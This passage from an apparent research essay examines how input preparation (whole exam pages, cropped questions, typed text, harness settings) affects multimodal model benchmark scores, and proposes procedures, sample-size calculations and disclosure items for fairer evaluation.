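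Urbanski and Peters ran a more controlled experiment in *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically* (2025). They took 720 questions based on the SAT, the American university admission test, and placed each one alone on a page at 300 dots per inch. They made 21 damaged versions of every page, with seven levels each of blur, noise with darkening, and tilted perspective. With the originals, this gave 15,840 images.

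The researchers asked three models to transcribe the questions and, in separate requests, to answer them. All three coped with slight damage but did much worse as the damage increased. Noise and darkness did less harm than tilting and blur. The two small models, versions of Llama and LLaVA, were especially bad at transcribing tilted pages. With the heaviest blur, both did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

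Blur affected Gemini 1.5 Pro much less, and only the heavier levels clearly lowered its score. At the heaviest level, where a person can hardly read the text, it still scored about as well as the small models did on clean pages. It may have picked up traces of letters that people can't see, or guessed missing words from the context. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, since the SAT papers were public.

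When the models misread text, they usually got whole words wrong instead of single letters. These errors are harder to notice because a sentence can still make sense with a wrong word in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's "rock salt" in the Korean exam was a mistake of this kind.

All three models are now old. Each page held only one question, so the experiment measures legibility well but can't show what happens when a model has to find one question on a crowded page.

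### Finding the question and its figure

Models can now copy a question's text from a page much more easily than they can find the figure that belongs to it. The *MathDoc* benchmark asks models to extract questions without solving them. It has 3,609 questions on 460 images, or about eight per image. The researchers chose the images from roughly 30,000 because they were difficult, with several columns, figures squeezed between blocks of text, and handwriting over the print.

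*MathDoc* scores text by how closely its characters match the original, and figures by whether the cropped picture keeps everything that matters. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% for text but 44% for figures, and GPT-4o scored 38% and 10%. The best extractor, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 85% and 59%. Another Qwen model had drafted the reference answers and judged the figures, which may have raised Qwen3-VL-30B's scores.

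*MessToClean* (Tuo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in RDEI-Exam, a collection of 12,472 images of maths papers that users uploaded to an education platform. GPT-5 scored 89% for text and 65% for figures, and GPT-4o scored 39% for text and 14% for figures.

The team also built software that draws a box around each question and figure, works out the reading order, matches figures to questions, and gives the model the cropped pieces. This raised GPT-4o's figure score from 14% to 58%, but GPT-5's by only half a point. GPT-4o evidently had great trouble finding and matching figures, while GPT-5 could already do it about as well as the software.

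In another test, Tuo and colleagues had four models check and correct their transcripts against either a crop of each question or the whole page. Text scores were 5.6 to 9.5 points lower with the whole page than with crops, and also lower than with no checking. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, scored 86% with no checking, 88% when it checked against crops and 79% when it checked against the page. With several questions in view, the models apparently changed text that was already right.

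As with the crops in the Korean exam, part of the gain may come from sharper print after resizing rather than from leaving out the neighbouring questions.

Crooked photographs are a separate problem. Four models averaged 66% for text on images rotated by quarter turns, but 27% on images rotated to angles in between, such as 45 degrees. A phone photo of an exam paper may cause this loss, which a flat scan avoids.

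Models can lose marks by making up parts of a question that they can't read. *MathDoc* includes 673 questions partly hidden by a fold, a stain or a torn edge, for which the correct response is to report that the question is unreadable. On the multiple-choice questions in this group, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about half the time and Qwen3-VL-30B only 14% of the time. Models often made up the missing part instead. In an exam, a model that did this could reason correctly but answer a different question from the one set.

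Cropping made models more likely to notice that a question was damaged. The team gave them 110 unreadable questions, first as part of a full page and then alone. Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly refused to answer only two in both formats, but models refused many more when they saw just the crop.

**Keeping track of several pages.** In a 2025 competition on Chinese university entrance papers, models analysed images of pages with about 1,000 tokens of text each. *Team PA-VCG's Solution for Competition on Understanding Chinese College Entrance Exam Papers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which scored 89.6%. The score reflects how well the model understood the papers' text and layout, so it isn't an exam mark.

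The winners, Wu and colleagues, used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters. At first it confused page numbers, so they labelled the images in the prompt "Page 1", "Page 2" and so on. It was also bad at telling whether an answer ran over several pages and which page the answer section started on, so they trained it on extra questions about these points.

Retraining made the biggest difference. Training only a small set of added parameters gave 75.6%, while retraining the whole model gave 88.3%. Better prompts and extra training on transcribed text added the last 1.3 points. A small model can therefore learn much of this page handling, and a general-purpose model's low score may partly reflect a lack of training on exam papers.

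These scores don't convert directly into lost exam marks. A model may be able to use a graph even if it can't draw an accurate box around it, and a transcript with a few wrong characters may still contain everything needed for the answer.

### Misreading the figure

In the Korean study, misread figures were the largest source of the errors that remained after people had typed the text. Similarly, in *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, the most common error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, which happened more often than taking a wrong approach to the problem.

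The newest models still make such mistakes, even on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

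That percentage depends partly on the mix of prompts. The researchers also built the test from prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. But extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense, because if a model miscounts the mugs, any further reasoning can still rely on the wrong number.

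The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Even small error rates add up over an exam. If a model had an independent 3% chance of misreading each of 20 questions, it would misread at least one in almost half of its attempts at the exam.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested harder visual tasks in *HumanSightBench*. They kept a question only if three ordinary people all answered it correctly, then removed questions that were easy for models, which left 2,876. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models but solved only 65.6% of the questions, even with three tries at each. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions and 58.0% of the text-reading questions, a category that includes finding the text and understanding its layout.

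These scores are low partly because Su and colleagues removed the easy questions, so the scores don't predict how GPT-6 Astra would do on an ordinary exam page. It scored higher on charts and other structured images, at 82.5%. The test still rules out image shrinking as a cause of the model's mistakes, because GPT-6 Astra received the images at their original size.

### Reading correctly but reasoning less

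Some models read a question perfectly well from a picture and then barely try to solve it. *Reading, Not Thinking* found this by testing seven models, six of them open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the other GPT-5.2. The researchers mostly used questions that consist entirely of text, so that a picture of a question contained exactly the same information as the typed version. They compared five kinds of input:

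- typed text
- a picture of the text, including the instructions
- a picture of the question with typed instructions
- a picture with a request to transcribe the text and then solve the problem in the same reply
- two separate requests, the first to transcribe the picture and the second to solve the problem from that transcript, now supplied as typed text.

The last of these distinguishes reading errors from solving errors. If a model misread the picture, its errors would carry over into the transcript and the second answer would suffer too, but if it read the picture well and solved the problem badly, its score should recover.

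The clearest results came from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths word problems for schoolchildren. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Model | Typed text | Picture | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
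| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when it worked from pictures and regained all of them when it worked from its own transcripts, so it could clearly read the questions. But when it worked from pictures, it gave answers with almost no working. Across the tests, its replies averaged 618 characters for typed text and only 32 for pictures, 17 of which were the required markers around the final answer.

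The researchers conclude that the gap arises because models reason less when given pictures, rather than because they read them poorly. This explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B very well and InternVL3-8B fairly well. But the other five models did about as well with pictures as with typed text, or slightly better, so the problem seems specific to certain models. On tests of knowledge, most losses were much smaller. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 92.3% to 90.9% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

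The transcript test also measures more than the accuracy of the transcripts. InternVL3-8B scored 10 points higher with its own transcripts than with the original text, and Pixtral scored 51 points higher. A transcript can't be more accurate than the original, so some other difference between the two requests must have helped. Transcripts lowered GPT-5.2's score, although it had no trouble with the pictures themselves.

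Models often lost marks when asked for a transcript and a solution in the same reply. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral scored zero on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Guessing would have scored higher, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in their replies. GPT-5.2's score on GSM8K fell from 96.5% to 77.9%. Ga and Chang used the same kind of prompt, so the models they tested may have lost some marks, although MMMU-Pro's transcription prompt made little difference on average.

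**What kinds of errors increased?** Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with typed text and 16.7% with pictures, while errors in the form of the answer rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. Written working can help to prevent both. The researchers classified 4,195 wrong answers with the help of GPT-5.2 and human reviewers. Agreement between people applying the categories was only moderate to substantial, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

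The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models kept their accuracy when the researchers halved the image's resolution, but did much worse at lower resolutions. Images had an advantage with research papers, but not with every kind of real document. On 100 questions about Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% with text and 71.7% when everything was in the image.

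To test whether training could fix the problem, the researchers collected a model's own worked solutions to typed questions and kept those with correct answers. They paired each solution with a picture of the same question, then trained the model to produce the solution from the picture. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 7,000 examples from GSM8K took about two hours on one processor and raised its score on pictured questions from 30.7% to 92.7%.

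The training changed only the language part of the model and left the part that processes images unchanged, so the picture must already have supplied the information the model needed. This is stronger evidence than the transcript test. The gains also carried over to other kinds of questions. After training on maths problems, InternVL3-8B doubled its score on MMLU questions shown as pictures, from 34% to 68%.

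This explanation probably accounts for less of the loss on whole exam pages. All but one of the models with page results in LiveK12Bench reason at length before they answer. *Reading, Not Thinking* also never makes a model choose between several exam questions on a page. Strong reasoning models can do very well with pictures of single questions. When ByteDance Seed gave Seed1.6-Thinking pictures of questions from JEE Advanced, the Indian engineering entrance exam, the model got every maths question right in all five rounds.

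### Can a picture hide a familiar question?

Models train on huge amounts of text, which can include old exams and their answers. A model that has memorised a question might recognise it as typed text but not as an image. Scores on typed questions would then include some marks for memory that scores on page images don't.

Nobody appears to have directly tested why models lose marks on unprepared pages. The nearest evidence comes from *Reading, Not Thinking*, which found that errors of factual recall and understanding made up almost the same share of wrong answers when models were given pictures as when they were given typed text. The paper takes this to mean that pictures leave a model's knowledge intact.

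The number of recall errors can rise even when their share of all errors stays the same. If a model makes 100 errors with typed text and 200 with pictures, and 30% are recall errors both times, its recall errors have doubled from 30 to 60. Knowing a fact is also different from remembering the wording of a particular question and the answer printed with it.

Losing the benefit of memorised questions can't explain the whole gap. Several model families also did worse with pictures in Pyeon and colleagues' maths test, which used questions too new for any model to have memorised.

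Memorization could still widen the gap on older exams. The Earth Science paper that Ga and Chang used was about six months old when they tested models on it, so some of its questions might have been in a model's training data. Whole-page results for the older LiveK12Bench questions, on which models scored higher, could help test this, but the team published none.

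## When is prepared input a fair way to test a model?

A model can lose marks in a chemistry exam because the print is small, the photograph is crooked or software has resized the image. Those lost marks are weak evidence of how good the model is at chemistry, so someone who only wants to measure that has a good reason to type the questions out.

### Separating reasoning from reading

Whether prepared input is fair depends on construct validity, which means whether a test measures what people say it measures. A score can include something irrelevant, as when tiny print lowers a chemistry score, or leave out part of what it is supposed to cover, as when a model "passes the exam" after somebody else has matched the diagrams to the questions. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that the choice of tasks and scoring methods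 often undermined the claims people based on the results.

Whether an input format is fair depends on the claim being tested. Typed questions are a fair way to test whether a model can solve problems about chemical equilibrium, and probably a better way than page images. They are not a fair basis for claiming that the model scored 90 on the exam, and for that claim Wang and colleagues are right to count human intervention as a fault.

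The best argument for typing out exam questions for a model comes from comparing it with human candidates. An 18-year-old who reads fluently loses almost no marks to finding and reading the questions, so her score mostly reflects how much chemistry she knows. A model's score on the same pages may mostly reflect how well it handles the layout. Its score on typed questions is therefore more useful for comparing the two at chemistry.

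This defence works for print and layout, but much less well for figures. In an Earth Science exam, reading a salinity graph is part of the science, and a written description does some of that reading for the model or even gives away the answer.

Testing a model on prepared input also assumes that it solves a problem equally well however the problem arrives. Qwen3-VL-8B is a counterexample, because it did hardly any working when it got maths problems as pictures. Its typed score fairly measured how it reasons about typed text, but a teacher who photographed a worksheet would have got a much worse result.

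### Software that does the preparation

Many products never give the model an unprocessed page. Anyone building a system to answer questions about documents has to choose whether to send the model page images, extracted text or both. *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, a paper by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, starts from this choice.

OCR text is cheaper and faster to use than page images. Across four models and two collections of documents, answering 100 questions about whole documents cost an average of $1.48 with text and $2.78 with images. Each answer took 3.7 seconds with text and 7.0 with images. A company can reasonably decide to run documents through OCR before giving them to its model, and a fair test of that product should include the OCR.

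The researchers also built a small program that uses only the words of the question to choose whether the model gets text or images. On a held-out set, it chose images for about 27% of the questions, and the model got 66.2% right overall. The model would have got 63.6% right if it had always been given text, and 67.7% if it had always been given images. Because nobody looks at the individual question before the program chooses, the program is part of the system being tested, and its bad choices should count against the score.

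A person who crops questions in Photoshop is not part of the system, because the model's next user won't have that person's help. One way to tell whether preparation is part of the system is to ask whether the same set-up could take a new exam paper without human help, as it could with Tuo and colleagues' cropping software.

*JFinBench* is a harder case, because a coding agent prepares the questions but a person checks every item. That check makes the process human preparation. Without the check, the pipeline would be automatic, and the model would be tested on input that included any errors the agent made.

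A score from an automatic pipeline measures the whole system, so it can mislead people about the model inside. In the 2026 ImageCLEF competition, adding OCR text lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by almost 13 points. The lower score would be fair for a product that adds OCR text, but it would understate what Qwen can do with the picture alone.

### Models that crop for themselves

Some models can now crop images themselves. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3, which can crop, zoom and rotate images while it reasons, scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in high-resolution pictures. The older o1, which couldn't do this, scored 69.7%. Since o3 was also a newer and stronger model, cropping can't account for the whole 26-point difference.

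This kind of cropping doesn't count as human preparation because the model has to find the question itself, and it loses the marks if it cuts off half a graph. A student does much the same by leaning closer to the paper. If the tool works on the original file, zooming may also recover print that became too small to read when software shrank the page.

A model often crops by running code, and code can do much more than crop. In Jung's newspaper test, Claude Opus 5.5 turned the PDF pages into images, which seems fair. But it also checked two questions in Python, which a candidate in the exam hall can't do.

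ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, switches off tools such as code interpreters by default and discloses any it allows. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small puzzle games in which the model could run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who played the same games had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

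### Help that human candidates get

Human candidates with a visual impairment or a reading difficulty may have someone read the questions aloud, and Brazil's ENEM has a booklet of spoken descriptions for its figures. If those candidates' marks count in full, it might seem fair to count a model's marks in full when its questions have been typed out for it.

Exam bodies don't allow every kind of help, though. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which sets common rules for the main exam boards in the United Kingdom, decides what help to allow based on what the paper tests. A reader may read the questions aloud in a history exam, but not the text in a paper or section that tests reading.

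The rules cover even single symbols. If a maths paper prints 2², the reader has to point to it and may not say "two squared", because knowing what the raised 2 means is part of the test. For the same reason, the reader may not read ">" as "greater than".

A typist who prepares an exam for an AI model could follow the same rule. They could type the expression as "2^2" rather than "two squared", which explains the symbol. Listing the points on the toy car's graph is closer to JCQ's rule than stating the trend, but even the list would give too much help if the exam tests graph reading.

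JCQ also treats people and software differently. It lets candidates use a computer reader, which turns text into speech, even in papers that test reading, where it doesn't allow a human reader. The candidate operates the software alone, and it can't hint at an answer by stressing an important word. An automatic pipeline differs in much the same way from a person preparing test inputs in Photoshop.

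Accommodations for human candidates don't justify preparing test input for a multimodal model. An exam board gives a blind candidate a reader because blindness has nothing to do with her knowledge of history. A company that sells a multimodal model advertises that the model can read images, so it can't reasonably ask for the same help when the test consists of images. Image descriptions are easier to justify for a text-only model, as long as they follow rules as strict as those for a blind candidate's reader.

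### When page images beat extracted text

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* found that text was the harder format for models, although people who prepare questions usually assume it is the easier one. The test used ServiceNow's own support articles, which are short and full of screenshots, and a public set of longer reports, papers and manuals. The table shows the average accuracy of four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini) on documents of up to 50 pages.

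| Documents | Pages supplied | OCR text | Page images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support articles | Only the relevant ones | 61.1% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Support articles | All | 63.0% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Public documents | Only the relevant ones | 56.4% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| Public documents | All | 57.1% | 65.6% | 64.2% |

Every model scored higher with images than with text in every row, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. Supplying both formats helped the two GPT models on the support articles but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on whole public documents from 69.0% to 62.3%.

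The researchers warn that part of the gap may come from their OCR software, which they describe as "not state of the art". It recovered between 82% and 97% of the words on three public tests. They argue in an appendix that weaker OCR would have widened the gap. That is probably true, but the same reasoning implies that better OCR would have narrowed it.

The text-only models also lacked screenshots, diagrams and other visual content that no OCR software could have supplied, and about 94% of the questions on the support articles needed such content. With typed exam questions, a person has usually checked the text and attached the figure. The result therefore doesn't show that models do better with a picture of an exam question than with a carefully typed version.

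The models also missed different questions in the two formats. For 19% to 25% of the questions, depending on the model and documents, the model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore does not convert a text score into an image score.

Choosing the pages for the model made surprisingly little difference. With images, average accuracy fell by one point on the support articles and 0.3 points on the public documents when the model had to search the whole document. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the whole document. This suggests that giving a recent model only the right pages helps it only a little. But half of the support articles had four pages or fewer, and a page in a manual doesn't usually contain five similar-looking numbered questions, as an exam page can.

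### How settings changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

The set-up can matter even more in tests other than exams. ARC-AGI-3 is the set of puzzle games in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its maze solver. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to finish a level. The player earns credit only for completed levels, and less if it used more actions than people did.

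A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

The lower scores come from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the harness discarded the model's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

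The higher scores come from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses the earlier part (compaction) instead of cutting it off. In OpenAI's own test, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger. With the model on its low reasoning setting, ARC Prize measured 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

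People chose these settings once for all the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. This differs from cropping or describing a question, because nobody looked at a grid and told the model which squares were a door. The adapter lets the model remember its recent reasoning, as every human player can. The standard harness does not, so in that respect it tests the model under harsher conditions than people played under.

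There is still a good case for the standard harness. After OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. Anyone comparing companies needs those labels. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal, but that score can't be fairly compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, which did not come from that harness.

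A harness built around particular games gives a model human help, even though it runs automatically, because somebody has studied the test and built part of the solution into the software. Noqta, a technology site, reports that with one such harness Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts scores from specialised harnesses on a separate leaderboard and warns readers not to treat them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

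The game's input format is harder to classify. People see a coloured picture, while in OpenAI's account the model gets a text version of each frame. If that text lists the colour of all 4,096 squares, it adds no information or interpretation, but the model no longer has to see the colours. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points out that a harness could also supply a summary of the objects on the grid, and that the benchmark doesn't settle which form to use. Whoever or whatever produces such a summary has already decided which squares belong together, which is a large part of the puzzle.

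## How should a test without human help be run and reported?

A researcher could repeat the three-format comparison on the newest models with some exam papers, their official answers and the following procedure.

### One exam in three formats

1. Take the original PDFs of exams published after the model's release, so that it can't have trained on them. Fix the instructions, settings and marking rules before the model sees any question.
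2. Keep every question. If one proves impossible to type out properly, leave it in the whole-page score and drop it only from the comparison with typed text.
3. Convert the pages to images, crop each question from those same images, then type out the text and save the figures separately. A second person checks the crops and the typing against the page.
4. Ask for one question per request in every format, with the same instruction and the same limit on the length of the reply. The whole-page version adds only the question number.
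5. Run the same version of the model several times on each format. Mix the formats together, so that a change on the provider's side can't affect only one of them.
6. Mark every answer by the same rules, and compare formats only on questions the model received in all of them.

The second step keeps material from being left out of the test because it is hard to prepare. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, tested eight models on Japan's board exam for radiologists. They left out the whole 2022 exam because they couldn't extract the relevant data from its PDF. A test that used page images would not have needed the extraction.

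The fourth step corrects a weakness in Ga and Chang's comparison, where each page request covered about five questions and each crop request only one. LiveK12Bench omits the sixth step, and its published score drops compare different sets of questions.

The whole-page score is the one to compare with a candidate's mark. As in the Korean test, the gain from whole page to cropped image reflects the help a model gets when people find the question and its figures for it. The gain from cropped image to typed text reflects the help it gets when people transcribe the print.

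Cropping can also enlarge the print that reaches the model, so the researcher could add a fourth version that keeps the full page's image size but has everything outside the crop painted white. If the model does as well on this version as on the crop, the neighbouring questions probably caused its trouble with the full page. If it does no better than on the full page, small print is the more likely cause.

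### How many questions does it need?

The number of questions needed for McNemar's test depends on the size of the gap between the two formats' scores and on how often the formats give different results.

Suppose the two formats give different results on 30% of questions, and the true gap is 10 points. The model then gets 20% of the questions right only when they are typed and 10% right only from the page. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits the standard formula for this to Connor (1987):

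*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² ÷ *g*²

*n* is the number of questions, *d* is the share of them with different results and *g* is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.30 and *g* = 0.10, the two terms in the bracket are 1.074 and 0.453. The square of their sum is 2.33, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 233 questions.

| True gap | Questions needed | Questions with different results | Expected split |
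|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 57 | 17 | 14 to 3 |
| 10 points | 233 | 70 | 47 to 23 |
| 5 points | 940 | 282 | 165 to 117 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. For a 10-point gap, a researcher would need about twelve exams the length of the Korean Earth Science paper. The formula is approximate, and the exact version of the test needs a few more questions, which matters most in the top row.

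Pairing, or testing both formats on the same questions, saves a lot of work. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for the spread of results with and without pairing. By those formulas, a researcher who used different questions for each format would need about 377 questions per format for a model that scores around 60%. Pairing made the test a median of 2.15 times as efficient across 40 comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

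The 30% is a guess. The share was 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's page and typed answers in the Korean test, and 19% to 25% in ServiceNow's tests of text against page images. It may be much lower for the best models, because they get few questions wrong in any format. If a model scored 95% on typed questions and 90% on pages, and 10% of its results differed, about 312 questions would be enough to detect the 5-point gap.

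Researchers can adjust the number of questions partway through a test if they based it on a bad guess. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how to do this in a clinical trial, using the number of pairs with different outcomes. In an exam study, researchers could count those pairs after the first hundred questions, without looking at which format was ahead, and recalculate how many questions they need in total.

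Hirano and colleagues' study had 233 questions. It used the same paired test to compare answers with and without the images, rather than page and typed formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 137 questions right without images and 162 with them, a statistically significant gain of 11 percentage points (p = 0.001). OpenAI's o3 rose from 156 to 168, a gain of five percentage points that was not significant (p = 0.126).

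That doesn't show that o3 got nothing from the images. If 30% of results differed, a test of this size would detect a true 5-point gap less than a third of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes the same problem in video tests, where its 200-question comparisons could reliably detect only gaps of 8 to 10 points, while the gains reported in that field are 1 to 5 points. LiveK12Bench's set of awkward layouts also has 200 questions, so even a matched version could easily miss a 5-point gap.

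**Repeated runs** can reduce the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows for several answers to each question. Suppose half of the variation in the 10-point example comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Five runs per format would then cut the number of questions from about 230 to 137. Even with unlimited runs, the test would still need 114 questions, because the format affects some questions more than others.

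A researcher also can't count 137 questions run five times as 685 separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model, between which there is no true difference. In an exam test, comparing two whole-page runs would show how many answers change when the format stays the same.

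**Showing that a gap has closed** takes more questions than finding one. A result of "no significant difference" may only mean the test was too small, so the researcher has to choose a margin, such as 5 points, and show that the gap lies inside it. If the true gap is zero and the two versions of the test give different results on 30% of questions, this takes about 1,030 questions for a 5-point margin and about 6,400 for a 2-point margin. If results differ on only 5% of questions, the 5-point margin takes about 170.

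### What the report should disclose

Readers can't work out how much help a model had unless the report tells them:

- who or what prepared each input, with which software, and whether the person describing a figure had seen the question or its answer
- which questions the researchers left out, and why
- the size of each image before and after the provider's software resized it
- how many pages and how many questions went into each request
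- whether the model received a question number, a page number or only the relevant pages
- which tools it could use, including cropping and running code
- how the researchers scored missing, cut-off or badly formatted answers, and how many there were
- the exact model version, the full prompt, the reasoning setting and the number of runs.

*EuraGovExam* already does some of this by stating its rules for tools, missing answers and image size. It keeps images at their original size unless they exceed a model's limit, in which case it shrinks them proportionally, following a rule in its public script.

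Published reporting standards cover how the model was run better than how the input was prepared. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test AI models. The checklist includes the model version, reasoning mode, tools, prompting and number of runs, but none of the item titles mentions preparing the input. A paper could complete all 13 items without reporting that someone had typed out the questions.

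Other standards address different gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether developers ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for companies' reports on tests of chemical and biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against STREAM and found that they included many details inconsistently and left a few out altogether.

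Medicine has separate checklists for clinical trials, prediction models and studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) audited 246 radiology papers using two of the newest checklists, MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. Only 28% of the papers reported the exact model version, 41% the full prompts and 23% how many times each question was asked.

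The audit's list of items doesn't cover how researchers prepared the images, although this can determine what a radiology score means. *Advancing clinical MRI exams with artificial intelligence*, a review, cites two studies in which ChatGPT's accuracy was 50% on neuroradiology cases and 94% on brain tumours. In both studies, people had described the image findings in words, and according to the review, the scores probably depend on how they did it.

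Gringras and Salahshoor's audit is much larger, covering 18,574 papers, of which they could examine 4,766 in full. Among the papers examined in full that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether it had used them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied. An AI model extracted these details, so individual papers may be misclassified, but errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

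Nobody appears to have counted how often papers disclose human preparation. The figures for simpler details give little reason to expect a high number.

A checklist may not change much by itself. In Suh and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with full prompts fell from 52% before TRIPOD-LLM was published to 30% afterwards. The later papers appeared within about five months of the checklist, so the work for many of them was probably finished before it came out.

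### Giving people the same format

Exam candidates work from whole pages, so their official marks are a suitable comparison for a model's whole-page score. Comparing them with the model's score on typed questions can reverse the result. Suppose a model scores 90% on typed questions and 70% on whole pages, while candidates score 75% and 73% respectively. The model is 15 points ahead on typed questions but three points behind on the exam the candidates sat.

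Researchers who test a model on crops or typed text should therefore give people the same crops or text. They should not assume without checking that people do equally well in both formats, as MMMU-Pro does when it estimates human scores. People may lose very few marks to page layout, but the comparison is partly meant to measure that loss. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for something similar. It says that a report with a human baseline should describe the conditions of the human test and how they differed from those of the AI's test.

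The AI's score and the human average also have to cover the same questions. If researchers drop ten hard questions, the national average no longer applies, and they need people's results on the remaining questions. Takami and colleagues' Japanese benchmark makes this possible by including students' results for each question, but most exam boards publish averages only for the whole exam paper.

### What it costs

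Whole pages are the easiest format to prepare, because the researcher only has to convert a PDF into images. Most of the work goes into the crops and typed text used for comparison. Pyeon and colleagues prepared 46 questions within two hours, although several people may have shared the work. At that pace, 233 questions would take about ten hours.

Establishing the correct answers can take more work than typing out the questions. Japan's radiology board publishes no official answers, so Hirano and colleagues needed at least three board-certified radiologists to agree on each one. The three who settled the 2024 answers had 18, 23 and 30 years of experience. Using an exam with a public answer key avoids this work.

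Whole pages use more computing, especially if every request includes the whole paper. At GPT-4o's 1,105 tokens a page, sending a four-page paper with each of 233 questions, five times over, would use about 5 million tokens. If the pages were the size of the Korean ones, GPT-6 Astra on its default setting would process about 80 million image squares for the same requests.

Based on their models' replies, Wang and colleagues assume that an answer averages 4,096 tokens. At that length, five runs of 233 questions in three formats would add about 14 million tokens. Sending one page at a time would cut the cost of the images, but someone would then have to choose the right page or let the model answer every question on each page.

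### What whole pages still leave out

LiveK12Bench uses clean screenshots of pages, and Wang and colleagues leave photographs of handwritten work to future research. Testers could cover ordinary phone photographs by printing the papers and photographing them under fixed conditions. The scores might be much lower, because models transcribed tilted pages badly in Tuo and colleagues' experiment.

Time limits are harder to imitate. Wang and colleagues cap the number of tokens a model may produce, including its private reasoning. On their questions with long chains of reasoning, a cap of about 3,200 tokens cut most models' accuracy to roughly half. Halving the default limit lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 13 points but GPT-5's by only one.

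A per-question token limit treats every token as the same amount of time, whatever the speed of the hardware. It also can't test whether a model would skip a hard question to save time for easier ones. To test that, researchers would have to give the model the whole exam in one request, with one token limit for all its answers.

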